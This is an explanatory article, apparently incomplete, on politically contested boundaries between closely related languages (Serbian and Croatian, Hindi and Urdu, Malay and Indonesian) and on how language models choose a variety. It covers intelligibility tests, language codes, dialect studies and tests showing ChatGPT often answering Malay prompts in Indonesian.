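# How language models should handle politically contested boundaries between closely related languages

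## When are two close languages one language or two?

Some languages are so close that their speakers can talk to one another without an interpreter, although governments, schools and many of the speakers regard them as separate. Examples include Serbian and Croatian, Hindi and Urdu, and Malay and Indonesian. In each case the boundary has a political history, and people still disagree about whether it separates two languages or two varieties of one. Large language models write all six. To do so, they must choose particular words, an alphabet and sometimes a name for the language, and those choices tend to fall on one side of the boundary.

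Suppose a user types *Napiši slovima: 1000* ("Write in letters: 1000"). The wording is ordinary in both Serbian and Croatian, so it doesn't show which standard the user writes. The answer is *hiljada* in standard Serbian and *tisuća* in standard Croatian, and there is no neutral word. A model that answers in Serbian must also choose a script, because Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The model could offer both words, but it would then have to say which is which, and labeling one "in Croatian" or "in the Croatian variant" takes a position on whether Serbian and Croatian are one language or two.

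Linguists often use the word "variety" for any form of speech or writing that a group shares, to avoid taking a position on whether it is a separate language.

### Mutual intelligibility

The obvious test is mutual intelligibility, or whether the speakers understand each other. It is the first criterion in *Scope of denotation for language identifiers*, the document that explains ISO 639-3, an international list of three-letter language codes. Two varieties normally count as one language if speakers of each understand the other "inherently", meaning they can do so without having to learn it. Serbian and Croatian pass this test easily. Indiana University's *Language Information* describes Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as mutually intelligible and treats them under a single heading.

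As a general rule, though, the intelligibility test has a logical problem. If A is the same language as B, then B is the same language as A, and if B is also the same language as C, then so is A. Understanding doesn't reliably follow either rule. Along a chain of villages, people may understand their neighbours perfectly well while those from the two ends cannot understand each other at all. Understanding also comes in degrees, from a word here and there to nearly everything, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. The ISO criteria require understanding "at a functional level", which leaves the cut-off to judgement.

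Understanding can also be lopsided. Michael Clyne, a linguist who edited a 1992 volume on 17 languages shared between countries, observed that people in the more powerful country are sometimes unfamiliar with the other country's variety, or do not understand it. His example, quoted in Muhr (2025), *The history of the theory of pluricentricity*, is that Brazilians do not generally know the Portuguese of Portugal. Clyne added that when speakers from the two countries meet, they generally converge on the dominant variety.

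How well speakers of one variety understand another depends partly on exposure. Language Log's *Abstand und ausbau* attributes the wide reach of Egyptian Arabic to Egypt's large population and its film and music industries. Someone who grew up watching Cairo films has in effect studied Egyptian Arabic, so it is hard to tell how much of their understanding is "inherent". Tests of the same two varieties could therefore give different results depending on whether a generation watches the neighbours' television.

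Register, the style of language that suits a situation, also matters. Hindi and Urdu have nearly identical grammar, according to Arora, Venkateswaran and Schneider (2021), in *Hindi–Urdu Adposition and Case Supersenses v1.0*, but their vocabularies differ, most of all in formal and literary writing. Even the word for "around" can differ. Hindi generally uses *cāroṁ or*, "on all four sides", while Urdu uses a word from Persian *gird*, "round". Two people who easily bargain over vegetables may not understand each other's newspaper editorials, and it is unclear which situation should count as the test.

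Under the ISO criteria, other considerations can override intelligibility in either direction. A common literature or a shared identity can make two varieties one language even where understanding is marginal. If speakers understand each other well enough to communicate but have well-established separate identities, their varieties can still count as two languages, particularly if a political border runs between the communities. The criteria therefore allow Serbian and Croatian to be classed as one language on the basis of intelligibility or as two on the basis of identity.

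### Distance and development

The German linguist Heinz Kloss argued in a 1952 book on the Germanic languages that a variety can count as a language in two different ways.

A language can count as separate from its neighbours in two ways. The first is by distance, in German *Abstand*. An Abstand language is so unlike its neighbours that a linguist would have to call it a language even if nobody had ever written in it. Basque, surrounded by Spanish and French and related to neither, is a clear example. The second is by development, *Ausbau*, or "building out". Kloss, quoted in Tosco's *Introduction* (2008), defines an Ausbau language as one that people have deliberately reshaped into "a vehicle of variegated literary expression". Its speakers write grammars and dictionaries for it, coin technical terms, and use it in settings where they previously used another language.

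Luxembourgish came to be counted as a language without having to become less like German. Even Luxembourgers had regarded it as a German dialect, but after the Second World War most of them wanted no association with Germany. Muhr recounts that Luxembourgish then gained an official spelling in 1946 and became an official language in 1984.

Development can still create distance between close languages, and this tends to happen in their learned vocabulary. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ausbau and Abstand languages* notes that Ausbau languages may be mutually intelligible yet take their learned words from different classical languages. Hindi takes them from Sanskrit and Urdu from Persian and Arabic, so the two differ more as the register becomes more formal.

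Joshua Fishman, a sociologist of language, rightly objected to treating Kloss's terms as opposite ends of a scale. In *Rethinking the Ausbau–Abstand dichotomy into a continuous and multivariate system*, he proposed separate variables, each a matter of degree. On this view, Serbian and Croatian have little distance between them and a great deal of separate development. The Bavarian speech of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, is closer to the reverse. *The cost of ignoring degrees of Abstand in defining a regional language*, by Leonardi and Tamburelli, used intelligibility to show that this Bavarian speech is some distance from Standard German, although it is usually labelled German.

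Linguists are not consistent here either. Many concede that a so-called dialect is distant enough from related varieties to count as a language, yet still reserve the word "language" for varieties that governments recognise. Tamburelli and Tosco (2021) criticise this habit in *Contested languages*. They accept that local tradition or a wish for easy communication can explain it, but they do not think it very scientific. So when a linguist writes that two varieties "are separate languages", it is worth checking whether the claim is about linguistic distance or government recognition.

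### One language with several centres

A language can develop several standard varieties and still be considered one language. A standard variety is one that is codified in dictionaries, grammars and spelling rules and taught in schools. English has an American and a British standard, but hardly anyone considers them separate languages in the way that Danish and Swedish are. Linguists call a language pluricentric when it has several standard varieties, each with its own national centre.

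Several linguists developed the idea of a pluricentric language. Elise Riesel, an Austrian-born linguist in the Soviet Union, wrote about the national language of Austria in 1953 and was the first to speak of "national varieties". William Stewart, writing in English in the 1960s, distinguished languages with a single accepted set of norms from "polycentric" ones, where several sets exist side by side. He also called a country's standard endonormative if it follows that country's own usage and exonormative if it follows a foreign model, a distinction that is still useful. In 1978, Kloss gave Portuguese in Portugal and Brazil as a typical pluricentric language, along with German and Dutch, and described the national varieties as having equal rights. Later work mostly starts from Clyne's 1992 definition, in which a pluricentric language has several interacting centres, each providing a national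 variety with at least some norms of its own.

Muhr, who supports the pluricentric model, doubts that the national varieties are equal. In most such languages, the dominant country's norms carry more prestige, including among educated people in the other country. Some German linguists reject the model altogether. Since the mid-1990s they have argued that nations cannot be linguistic centres, because usage overlaps across borders and varies within them. Muhr answers with a study of a 19-billion-word collection of texts and maintains that the national varieties of German are real. Whoever is right about German, the overlap matters because a word that one country's dictionary prefers may be in daily use across the border.

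Clyne thought that pluricentricity is sometimes the first stage in a language's separation into two. By 1992 Clyne judged that Hindi and Urdu had completed this separation, as had Indonesian and Malay, and that Croatian and Serbian had done so "to some extent". Nearly thirty years later, Arora and colleagues describe Hindi and Urdu as diverging registers of one pluricentric language. Nomoto (2023), in *Issues Surrounding the Use of ChatGPT in Similar Languages*, likewise calls Malay and Indonesian two standard varieties of the same language, linguistically speaking, but insists that software must keep them apart. These classifications could all be consistent with the same facts of grammar. Clyne was writing about nations and their norms, while Arora and colleagues were writing guidelines for labelling case markers and postpositions, a task that depends mostly on what the two varieties share.

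### Scripts and codes

Script is a separate matter, though people often treat different scripts as proof of different languages. A Serbian text keeps the same words when someone converts it from Cyrillic to Latin letters. Arora and colleagues could cover Hindi and Urdu in one set of guidelines partly because they transcribed every example into Latin letters, which removes the most visible difference between Hindi in Devanagari and Urdu in its Arabic-based script.

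Librarians once classified Serbian and Croatian books by script. According to the cataloguing guide *Bosnian, Croatian, and Serbian (BCS)*, the code *scc* stood for "Croatian or Serbian" in Cyrillic and *scr* for the same in Latin letters, so a Belgrade novel printed in Latin letters had the same code as one from Zagreb. Cataloguers now use *srp* for Serbian and *hrv* for Croatian, whatever the alphabet. The final step in this change came in 2008, at the request of both countries' national libraries and standards bodies (Hjulstad, 2008, *ISO 639 RAs-JAC decision re Serbian and Croatian*). Software that also needs the script adds it to the language tag, the code a program uses to name a variety, so *srp_Latn* is Serbian in Latin letters and *srp_Cyrl* is Serbian in Cyrillic.

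The code lists use the term "macrolanguage" for varieties that are one language for some purposes and several for others. The component languages must be very closely related, and people must recognise them as a single language in some domain. The macrolanguage code for Malay is *msa*, and Ethnologue's *Malay* lists 36 languages under it, including Indonesian (*ind*) and Standard Malay (*zsm*), the official language of Malaysia. "Malay" can therefore mean the whole group or one member of it, an ambiguity Nomoto warns readers about. A Malaysian who asks a chatbot for *bahasa Melayu* means *zsm*, but a dataset labelled *msa* could contain Indonesian.

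Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian share the macrolanguage code *hbs*, for Serbo-Croatian, and each also has its own code. The abbreviation BCMS covers all four without implying that they are one language or four. An older two-letter code, *sh*, means the same as *hbs*. In *Proposed forms for Serbo-Croatian and related languages*, Ewell (2026) proposed replacing *sh* with *hbs* in the registry of language tags, while keeping the advice that most modern users should prefer the four separate codes. Glottolog, a catalogue that linguists use, lists *Serbian-Croatian-Bosnian* as a single language under *hbs*, so the number of languages depends on which list a reader consults. Hindi and Urdu, despite their shared grammar, have separate codes, *hin* and *urd*, and no macrolanguage above them.

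### Form, name and institution

Much of the confusion about whether two close languages are one or two goes away when three questions are separated: how similar the forms are, what people call each variety, and which institution sets its norm. The institution may be an academy, a ministry or, as with English, the editors of dictionaries. Arguments about whether Serbian and Croatian are the same language often mix these questions, with one side citing shared grammar and the other citing a constitution or a school curriculum.

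Kajkavian, a group of dialects in northern Croatia, is the clearest evidence that linguistic distance and language status are separate questions. Standard Croatian is based on a variety of Shtokavian instead, as are standard Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, according to the encyclopedia entry *Croatian language*. In 2014 the authority that maintains ISO 639-3 rejected a request to give Kajkavian its own code. In the ruling, reproduced in Ewell (2014), *ISO 639-3 rejection of "Kaikavian"*, the authority conceded that the request had merit and that parts of Kajkavian seem not to be intelligible with the Shtokavian base of Croatian. But the older part of the standard had recognised Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian "based on national boundaries rather than linguistic factors", and separating Kajkavian from *hrv*, the code for Croatian, would have made existing library catalogues incoherent. Croatian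 therefore includes dialects that seem not to be mutually intelligible, while standard Croatian and standard Serbian count as separate languages even though they share a base and are much closer to each other.

Austria published its own national dictionary in 1951, partly to show political independence from Germany. The dictionary gave it a norm-setting institution of its own, but Austria kept the name "German" for its language.

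Linguists can measure the first of these things, form. They can count shared vocabulary, and they can play recordings to listeners and score how much they understand. Nomoto, for example, cites an estimate that about 10% of the lexicon differs between Malay and Indonesian. But linguists cannot work out the name or the institution from these results. Someone counting the world's languages could set a threshold and treat any two varieties above it as one language. This would probably merge Serbian with Croatian and might well split off Kajkavian, but it would not change what a Croatian teacher calls the subject or which dictionary the teacher uses to mark essays.

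Institutions can also create differences in form between two varieties, and a linguist who measures afterwards will find them. For example, Noah Webster's 1806 American dictionary included spellings chosen to differ from British ones, to support the new nation, and Americans still use some of them.

Comparing the two standards can show that the request *Napiši slovima: 1000* is correct in both and that the answer differs. A model needs information about the user and the user's institutions, rather than grammar, to know whether the user calls the language Serbian, Croatian or something else, and whose dictionary the reply should follow.

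## What separates Serbian from Croatian, Hindi from Urdu, and Malay from Indonesian?

People who know both Serbian and Croatian can usually tell which one they are reading after a line or two. They look for markers, which are words, spellings and constructions that belong to only one variety of a pair, such as *tisuća*, the Croatian word for a thousand. A sentence with no markers is correct in both varieties, and readers can't tell from its wording which one the author intended. The three pairs differ in how many markers an ordinary sentence contains and how reliable they are.

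### Serbian and Croatian

Take the sentence "Tomorrow I will buy bread and milk":

- Serbian: *Sutra ću da kupim hleb i mleko.*
- Croatian: *Sutra ću kupiti kruh i mlijeko.*

Serbian and Croatian share *sutra* ("tomorrow"), *ću* ("I will") and *i* ("and"). Bread is *hleb* in Serbian and *kruh* in Croatian, while milk is the same word with two spellings. After *ću*, Croatian uses the infinitive *kupiti* ("to buy"), and Serbian uses the clause *da kupim* ("that I buy"). A Serbian writer may also use the infinitive, so *ću kupiti* is only weak evidence that a text is Croatian. *Ću da kupim* is stronger evidence that it isn't, because a Croatian teacher would correct the phrase.

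The two spellings of "milk" go back to a single vowel in Proto-Slavic, the ancestor of the Slavic languages. It became *e* across most of Serbia (the ekavian pronunciation) and *je* or *ije* in the dialects behind the other standards (ijekavian). People spell these words as they say them, so the difference appears in writing throughout the vocabulary, as in *pesma* and *pjesma* ("song") or *devojka* and *djevojka* ("girl"). In *Borders and boundaries in Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian*, Ljubešić, Miličević Petrović and Samardžić (2018) compiled a list of such pairs, containing 146,864 word forms, for a computer search.

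Standard Croatian uses only the Latin alphabet, while Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic. A Serb could also write the sentence above as *Сутра ћу да купим хлеб и млеко*. Text in Cyrillic is therefore not standard Croatian, but text in Latin letters may still be Serbian. The Bosnian and Montenegrin standards also accept both alphabets, though Latin is more common.

Nineteenth-century reformers deliberately created much of the similarity between the Serbian and Croatian standards. The South Slavs lived mostly under Austrian or Ottoman rule, and no single city had the power to impose a standard on all of them. Vuk Karadžić, a Serb, proposed one based on the ijekavian dialects. People in Zagreb spoke Kajkavian, but the Illyrian movement there switched to Karadžić's base because it wanted to unite the South Slavs, according to the Wilson Center's *Language, Nationalism and Serbian Politics*.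 People in Belgrade and Novi Sad kept their own *e*, as in *mleko* ("milk"). The ijekavian form *mlijeko* now looks Croatian beside it, although Karadžić had recommended such forms to everyone.

In the 1930s Serbs tried to impose ekavian on the ijekavian regions of the Yugoslav kingdom, and in 1941 the fascist Independent State of Croatia proclaimed Croatian its official language. Socialist Yugoslavia returned to a joint Serbo-Croatian. Its codifiers recognised an eastern and a western variant in the 1960s, and from 1974 each of the four Serbo-Croatian-speaking republics could have its own standard idiom. The standards have developed separately since Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s. Runić (2025), in *Jezički raskol u ‘stvarnom’ i digitalnom okruženju*, describes how Croatian planners moved their standard away from Serbian and towards purism, a preference for native words over borrowed ones.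 Serbian planners increasingly emphasised Cyrillic, while those in Bosnia and Montenegro promoted words and sounds that set their standards apart.

### Distances between the four countries

People do not always write as their dictionaries recommend. To see how they do write, Ljubešić and colleagues collected Twitter posts from mid-2013 to the end of 2016 and kept those with a location in Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro or Serbia. They chose 16 features in which a writer has two options, such as *e* or *je*. Their final collection had 693,111 posts by 13,102 people, and every post contained at least one of these features.

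For each feature, the study calculated how often each country used each of the two options. It then compared each pair of countries using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where P and Q are the two countries' proportions, M is the average of P and Q, and D measures how far one set of proportions departs from another. The divergence is zero when both countries use the options in the same proportions, and largest when each country uses only the option that the other avoids. The distance between two countries is the average of their divergences across the 16 features.

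| Countries | Distance |
|---|---|
| Croatia and Serbia | 0.222 |
| Croatia and Montenegro | 0.163 |
| Croatia and Bosnia | 0.116 |
| Bosnia and Serbia | 0.048 |
| Montenegro and Serbia | 0.047 |
| Bosnia and Montenegro | 0.016 |

Croatia is further from each of the other three than those three are from one another. On these figures Bosnian usage is also much closer to Serbian than to Croatian, but that depends on giving every feature the same weight. Choices like the one between *kemija* and *hemija* ("chemistry") made up 0.25% of the occurrences in a sample balanced by country area, and the choice between *e* and *je* made up about 35%, yet each contributes one sixteenth of the distance. Four features account for 81% of all occurrences, and the researchers note that these four bring Bosnia much closer to Croatia. Someone reading an ordinary page of Bosnian would see *ije* repeatedly and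 might never see a word like *kemija*, so the page would probably look more Croatian to them than the table suggests.

The researchers also mapped where each form is unusually common. Twelve of the 16 features followed state borders, though not always the same ones. Four set Croatia apart from the rest and two set Serbia apart. The other six put Croatia and Bosnia on one side, with Montenegro and Serbia on the other. Some examples:

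| Meaning | Serbian form | Croatian form | Bosnia leans to | Montenegro leans to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | *mleko* | *mlijeko* | Croatian | Croatian |
| woman teacher | *profesorka* | *profesorica* | Croatian | Croatian |
| I like to write | *volim da pišem* | *volim pisati* | Croatian | Serbian |
| I will write | *pisaću* | *pisat ću* | Croatian | Serbian |
| to cook | *kuvati* | *kuhati* | Croatian | Serbian |
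| many | *mnogo* | *puno* | Croatian | Serbian |
| nobody | *niko* | *nitko* | Serbian | Serbian |
| yesterday | *juče* | *jučer* | Serbian | Serbian |
| chemistry | *hemija* | *kemija* | Serbian | Serbian |

A country can lean towards a form without most of its people using it, because the maps compare each place with the rest of the region. Individual writers also mix forms from different columns, so a single marker in a short message is weak evidence of where the writer lives. One user in Croatia asked *šta kuhate?* ("what are you cooking?"), which has the Croatian *h* but uses *šta* for "what" instead of the standard Croatian *što*. A user in Bosnia wrote *kuvam* ("I cook") without the *h*.

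To measure how uniform usage is in each country, the researchers averaged the share of the less common option across 16 features. A score of 0 would mean that everyone always chose the same form for each feature, and 0.5 that every feature was evenly split. Bosnia was the most varied at 0.23, followed by Montenegro at 0.19, Croatia at 0.18 and Serbia at 0.14. Croatia scored higher than Serbia despite its reputation for strict norms. The researchers suggest that Croatia's norms became strict because its dialects were so different, and that they never removed those dialects from everyday speech. In Serbia, by contrast, people in the main cities already spoke something close to the standard.

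The study leaves out nouns such as *hleb* and *kruh* because individual nouns appear too rarely on Twitter to map. Reference works usually list such nouns as the most prominent differences, so the study's distances may understate how different Serbian and Croatian texts look to a reader.

### Why *ije* does not reveal nationality

Politics partly explains Bosnia's high score. The country has three official languages, Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, and Tolimir-Hölzl, in *Language attitudes in the Republika Srpska*, ranks their creation among the most important recent cases of standardisation. According to Runić, Bosnia's Serbs and Croats take their norms from Belgrade and Zagreb, and Sarajevo in practice sets the norm only for Bosniaks. The Twitter maps fit this account. In southern Bosnia, where many Croats live, people lean towards *kemija* and *jučer*, unlike the rest of the country. In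 mostly Serb areas of the centre and north, they lean towards *kuvati* and *pisaću*.

Serbs in Bosnia say and write *mlijeko* rather than *mleko*, like their neighbours, and this is correct Serbian. Miletić and Miletić (2024) point out in *A Gold Standard with Silver Linings* that Serbian is the only one of the four standards that accepts both pronunciations. A Bosnian Serb might write *Sutra ću da kupim hljeb i mlijeko*, using the Serbian word for bread in its ijekavian spelling, and a Bosniak might write the same sentence and call it Bosnian.

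In the 1990s the government of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of Bosnia, tried to make pronunciation match nationality by requiring ekavian in official use. AIM Press' *With Ekavian Dialect Against Reason* reported that the rule covered kindergartens, schools and broadcasters, with heavy fines for anyone who refused. The fines suggest that many Bosnian Serbs did not already use ekavian forms such as *mleko* ("milk").

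Miletić and Miletić had volunteers read people's Twitter posts and asked them which country each writer came from, rather than which language the posts were in, because a person may write like everyone else in the country and still name the language after an ethnic group. By contrast, Runić reports that Google Translate treats Serbian as ekavian and Cyrillic, so a Bosnian Serb who selects "Serbian" gets *млеко*.

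### Hindi and Urdu

In conversation, Hindi and Urdu speakers often use the same sentences. The differences show in more formal language, as in "I am waiting for your answer":

- Formal Hindi: *maiṁ āpke uttar kī pratīkṣā kar rahā hūṁ* (मैं आपके उत्तर की प्रतीक्षा कर रहा हूँ)
- Urdu: *maiṁ āpke javāb kā intizār kar rahā hūṁ* (میں آپ کے جواب کا انتظار کر رہا ہوں)

The Hindi and Urdu sentences use entirely different scripts but share most of their words. In both, *maiṁ* is "I", *āpke* is "your" and *kar rahā hūṁ* is "am doing", so the literal meaning is "I am doing the waiting of your answer". The two nouns differ. For "answer", the Hindi sentence has *uttar*, from Sanskrit, and the Urdu has *javāb*, which came from Arabic through Persian. For "waiting", the Hindi has *pratīkṣā*, also from Sanskrit, and the Urdu has *intizār*, also from Arabic. The word for "of" changes from *kī* to *kā* because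 in both languages it agrees with the noun that follows, and *pratīkṣā* is feminine while *intizār* is masculine.

Hindi and Urdu are harder to separate than the example suggests, because the second sentence is also good Hindi. Many Hindi speakers would say *javāb* and *intizār* in conversation, and could write them in Devanagari without anyone thinking they had changed language. A wide range of ordinary usage between the most Sanskritised Hindi and the most Persianised Urdu belongs to both languages.

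Banerjee and Varshney (2026), in *A Pāṇinian Foundation for Indic Language Processing*, describe everyday Hindi and Urdu as near-dialects of a single language and their formal forms as mutually unintelligible. A Hindi newspaper calls the prime minister *pradhān mantrī* and an Urdu one uses *vazīr-e-āzam*, and a reader who knows only one title cannot guess the other. They add that the grammar stays the same at every level of formality. They are arguing for common software for all the languages of India, which gives them a reason to stress what the languages share. But Arora and colleagues also assumed a shared grammar when they wrote guidelines for both Hindi and Urdu after labelling only a literary Hindi text.

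Even within Hindi, writers do not treat Sanskrit words and their Persian or Arabic synonyms as interchangeable. Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, chose 135 pairs of Hindi synonyms, each with one word from Sanskrit and one from Persian or Arabic. A program converted each word into a list of 200 numbers based on the five words before and after it wherever it occurred in a large collection of Hindi text. Bakowski then trained a classifier on 80% of the words to predict their origin and tested it on the other 20%. Over 100,000 random splits, it was right about 88% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

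All the text was Hindi, so this result does not make the Persian and Arabic words Urdu. It suggests that Hindi writers still use the two sets of words in different contexts, centuries after the borrowing. Bakowski describes the two layers of vocabulary as a continuum whose ends differ mainly in style, culture and religious association, but the result does not show which of these differences the classifier detected. The classifier also often misclassified about a fifth of the words.

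Persian was a language of courts, administration and literature across much of India from roughly the eleventh century to the eighteenth, and northern speech absorbed many Persian words long before anyone saw Hindi and Urdu as rivals. The split into two standards came mostly in the nineteenth century. In 1837 the British dropped Persian as the language of the law courts. Urdu replaced it in much of northern India, and Hindi campaigners demanded the use of Devanagari over the following decades. Hindi writers drew more heavily on Sanskrit, while Urdu writers drew more on Persian and Arabic. Mohandas Gandhi hoped that independent India would adopt a common language, Hindustani, written in both scripts. After the partition of 1947, however, Pakistan chose Urdu as its national language, and India chose Hindi in Devanagari as the official language of its central government.

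By then many people associated Hindi with Hindus and Urdu with Muslims, and the scripts strengthened the association. Devanagari is the usual script for Sanskrit, the language of Hindu scripture, and the Urdu script descends from the one used for the Qur'an. Individual words can carry the same association. A writer who needs a word for "prayer" can choose *prārthanā*, from Sanskrit, or *duā*, from Arabic, and readers may infer whether the prayer is Hindu or Muslim. But if they also infer the writer's religion, they may well be wrong. Millions of Indian Muslims read and write Hindi, and the novelist Premchand, a Hindu, wrote in Urdu before turning to Hindi.

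A reader or a program can tell Hindi from Urdu by the first letter when each is written in its native script. But many people type Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, especially on phones, which removes this cue. *Mujhe pani chahiye* ("I need water") could come from Lahore or Lucknow. Nothing in the sentence identifies it as Hindi or Urdu, so neither label would be wrong, and a reply in either native script would pick a language the user hadn't specified.

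A longer message helps only if it contains words that distinguish Hindi from Urdu. *Pratiksha* is good evidence of Hindi, but *intezar*, as people often spell *intizār*, is ordinary in both languages. A reader who counts every Persian word as a sign of Urdu will therefore mislabel a good deal of everyday Hindi. Neither language has a fixed spelling in Latin letters either, so the last word of the sentence about water can appear as *chahiye*, *chahie* or *chaiye*.

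### Malay and Indonesian

Malay and Indonesian nearly always appear in Latin letters. Malay also has an Arabic-based script, Jawi, which Malaysians still use for some religious and official purposes. Here is "She went to the hospital by car":

- Malay: *Dia pergi ke hospital dengan kereta.*
- Indonesian: *Dia pergi ke rumah sakit dengan mobil.*

Malay and Indonesian share *dia* ("he" or "she"), *pergi* ("go"), *ke* ("to") and *dengan* ("with" or "by"). Malay borrowed *hospital* from English, while the Indonesian *rumah sakit*, literally "sick house", follows the Dutch *ziekenhuis*. For "car", Malay has *kereta* and Indonesian has *mobil*. In Indonesian, *kereta* usually means a train, so an Indonesian could recognise every word of the Malay sentence *Dia pergi ke hospital dengan kereta* and still think the person went by train.

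Words like *kereta*, with the same form but different meanings, are called false friends. Ng, Susanto and Cambria (2021), in *MICE*, found some while compiling lists of emotion words. *Galau*, for example, means "uncertain" or "indecisive" in Indonesian and "commotion" in Malay. Indonesian has also taken emotion words from Javanese that Malay lacks, among them *kangen* ("to miss someone") and *ngambek* ("sulking"). A program can search for these Javanese loans to help tell the two varieties apart, but false friends are much less useful because they are spelled the same in both and differ only in meaning.

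Malay was a trading language in the ports of the archipelago for centuries. In 1824 Britain and the Netherlands divided the region between them, roughly along the Strait of Malacca. Malay then picked up words and spelling conventions from English on the British side and from Dutch on the Dutch side. At a youth congress in 1928, Indonesian nationalists adopted Malay as the language of national unity and called it *bahasa Indonesia*. Far more people spoke Javanese as their mother tongue, but choosing Malay avoided favouring the largest ethnic group. Malaya made Malay its national language when it became independent in 1957.

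The Indonesian and Malaysian governments later brought their standards closer together, while those in the former Yugoslavia moved apart. In 1972 the two governments introduced a common spelling. The word for "grandchild", which had been spelled *tjutju* in Indonesia and *chuchu* in Malaysia, became *cucu* in both.

### How much of the vocabulary differs?

Nomoto's estimate that about 10% of the lexicon differs between Malay and Indonesian suggests that the two varieties are very close. A comparison in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) seems to suggest the reverse. Antall and Saha wanted to know whether they could pool Malay and Indonesian text for an experiment. They used FLORES+, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages for testing machine translation. They compared the Malay and Indonesian versions of 997 sentences and found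 no identical pairs.

They also measured edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other. Researchers usually divide this number by the length of the longer sentence, so 0 means no change and 1 means every character changes. The average for Malay and Indonesian was 0.425, or roughly 42 changes for every 100 characters. Of all the distinct word forms in the two sets of translations, 39.1% occurred in both. If the two vocabularies were about the same size, around 56% of the word forms in each also appeared in the other.

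A 10% difference in vocabulary alone does not easily explain these figures. If one word in ten differed and everything else stayed the same, a twenty-word sentence would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being identical in both languages, and about 120 of the 997 sentences should have matched.

A large part of the gap probably comes from the translators. They worked separately from English and chose their own synonyms and word order, as any two translators would within a single language. One Indonesian might translate "The storm destroyed many houses" as *Badai itu menghancurkan banyak rumah*, while another might prefer *Banyak rumah hancur akibat badai itu*, "Many houses fell apart because of the storm". Both are good Indonesian, yet the edit distance between them is large. The distance between independent translations therefore includes differences in the translators' choices as well as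 differences between the languages.

A fairer test would have two Indonesians translate the same sentences separately and use the distance between their versions as a baseline. Another would count the changes a Malaysian editor made to an Indonesian text when asked to change only what was wrong for Malaysian readers. The Twitter study of BCMS avoided much of this problem by counting only choices between two forms with the same function. Antall and Saha didn't need a baseline because they only had to decide whether to mix the two sets of text, but their figures don't show how much of an Indonesian sentence a Malaysian would need to change.

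The 10% estimate also has weaknesses. It describes the lexicon, and the share of words on a page may be different because some words occur thousands of times more often than others. The estimate also depends on whether words like *kereta*, which both varieties have, are counted as shared or different. Such decisions can change a count considerably. When Ng and colleagues went through dictionaries of both varieties, they found 6,657 emotion expressions in Indonesian and 3,750 in Malay. The numbers of words that name an emotion directly were close, at 609 and 554. The gap came almost entirely from words that provoke emotion, such as insults and endearments, and deciding which words belong in that category is partly a matter of judgement.

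### The ASEAN proposal

Indonesia has about 280 million people and Malaysia about 34 million. Many Indonesians grew up speaking Javanese, Sundanese or another regional language and learned Indonesian at school, but Indonesian still has far more speakers than Malaysian Malay.

This imbalance became a diplomatic issue in March 2022, when Malaysia's prime minister, Ismail Sabri Yaakob, proposed making Malay the second language of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose working language is English. He pointed out that people speak Malay in several member states besides Malaysia. Indonesia's education minister, Nadiem Makarim, rejected the proposal in early April. He said that Indonesian had the stronger claim because of its history, legal standing and international reach, but that the matter needed further study and discussion.

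The case for the proposal depends largely on whether "Malay" includes Indonesian. If it does, Malay is the most widely spoken language in the region, and the proposal gives it a status that reflects this. For most Indonesians, though, *Melayu* is the language of one ethnic group among hundreds, and the national language has been called Indonesian since 1928. From their point of view, a much smaller country was asking them to use its name for their language in ASEAN.

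### Names, scripts and size

Two BCMS speakers can agree on every word of a sentence and still disagree about what language it is in. Ljubešić and colleagues quote the 2011 census of Montenegro, a country of about 620,000 people. Asked for their mother tongue, 265,895 people said Serbian and 229,251 said Montenegrin. Others said Bosnian, Bosniak, Croatian, Serbo-Croat or Montenegrin-Serbian, while 3,318 answered "mother tongue" and 24,748 declined to say. The researchers say that someone familiar with the country could treat ten of the answers, given by about 90% of the population, as names for the same thing. They add that this would ignore the need people feel for different names, which the census had recorded.

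The scripts of Hindi and Urdu cause more trouble than the names. People see the script before they read a word, and many associate it with a religion. An Urdu speaker who gets a reply in Devanagari may be unable to read it, or may object to it, even if every word would sound normal aloud.

Script is rarely an issue between Malay and Indonesian, but the difference in population is. Indonesia has about eight times as many people as Malaysia, whereas Miletić and Miletić's figures give Serbia fewer than twice as many as Croatia. Web text in both standards collected under the single label "Malay" will probably be mostly Indonesian. A collection can also be lopsided without such a large gap in population. Twitter use varied so much between the BCMS countries that Serbia supplied 81% of the posts in the 2018 study and Croatia about 4%.

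## Which variety do language models write, and why?

In May 2023, Nomoto gave ChatGPT 100 Malay prompts on subjects including health, history and religion, worded to be as clearly Malay as possible. ChatGPT answered 66 in Indonesian, 31 in Malay and three in a mix of the two.

ChatGPT was asked how Malay and Indonesian differ in a prompt that used the Malay word for "difference", *perbezaan*, but it used the Indonesian form, *perbedaan*, throughout its reply. In the same reply, it explained that Malaysians use the word *kereta* for a *mobil*, defining the Malay word for a car with the Indonesian one. Nomoto, Moeljadi and Farhan Athirah Abdul Razak describe this reply in *Masalah teknologi dan isu sosial berkaitan penggunaan ChatGPT dalam bahasa Melayu* (2024). In one of the mixed replies, about the Japanese occupation of Malaya, ChatGPT wrote largely in Indonesian but repeated the Malay name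 for Japan, *Jepun*, from the question. It switched once to the Indonesian *Jepang* near the end.

A model's default variety is the one it writes when neither the request nor the context specifies one. Nomoto's prompts were in recognisable Malay, which indicated a variety, so ChatGPT's tendency to write Indonesian was strong enough to override the language of the question.

With a sample of only 100 prompts, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 56% to 75%. Nomoto did not try Indonesian prompts, because Indonesian users did not seem to have the problem. The test used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and Nomoto warned that the paid version might behave differently.

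### Recognising Malay without answering in it

Nomoto first suspected that ChatGPT was failing at language identification (detecting which language a text is in) and mistaking Malay for Indonesian. To check, Nomoto took 600 sentences, half Malay and half Indonesian, from newspapers, translated news reports and short stories, and asked ChatGPT in English which language they were in.

The results depended on the wording of the question. Given the options "Malay or Indonesian", ChatGPT recognised 93% of the Malay sentences, but it also labelled many Indonesian sentences as Malay. When Nomoto replaced "Malay" with "Malaysian", the figure fell to 64%. Some of the difference may be because "Malay" can also cover Indonesian.

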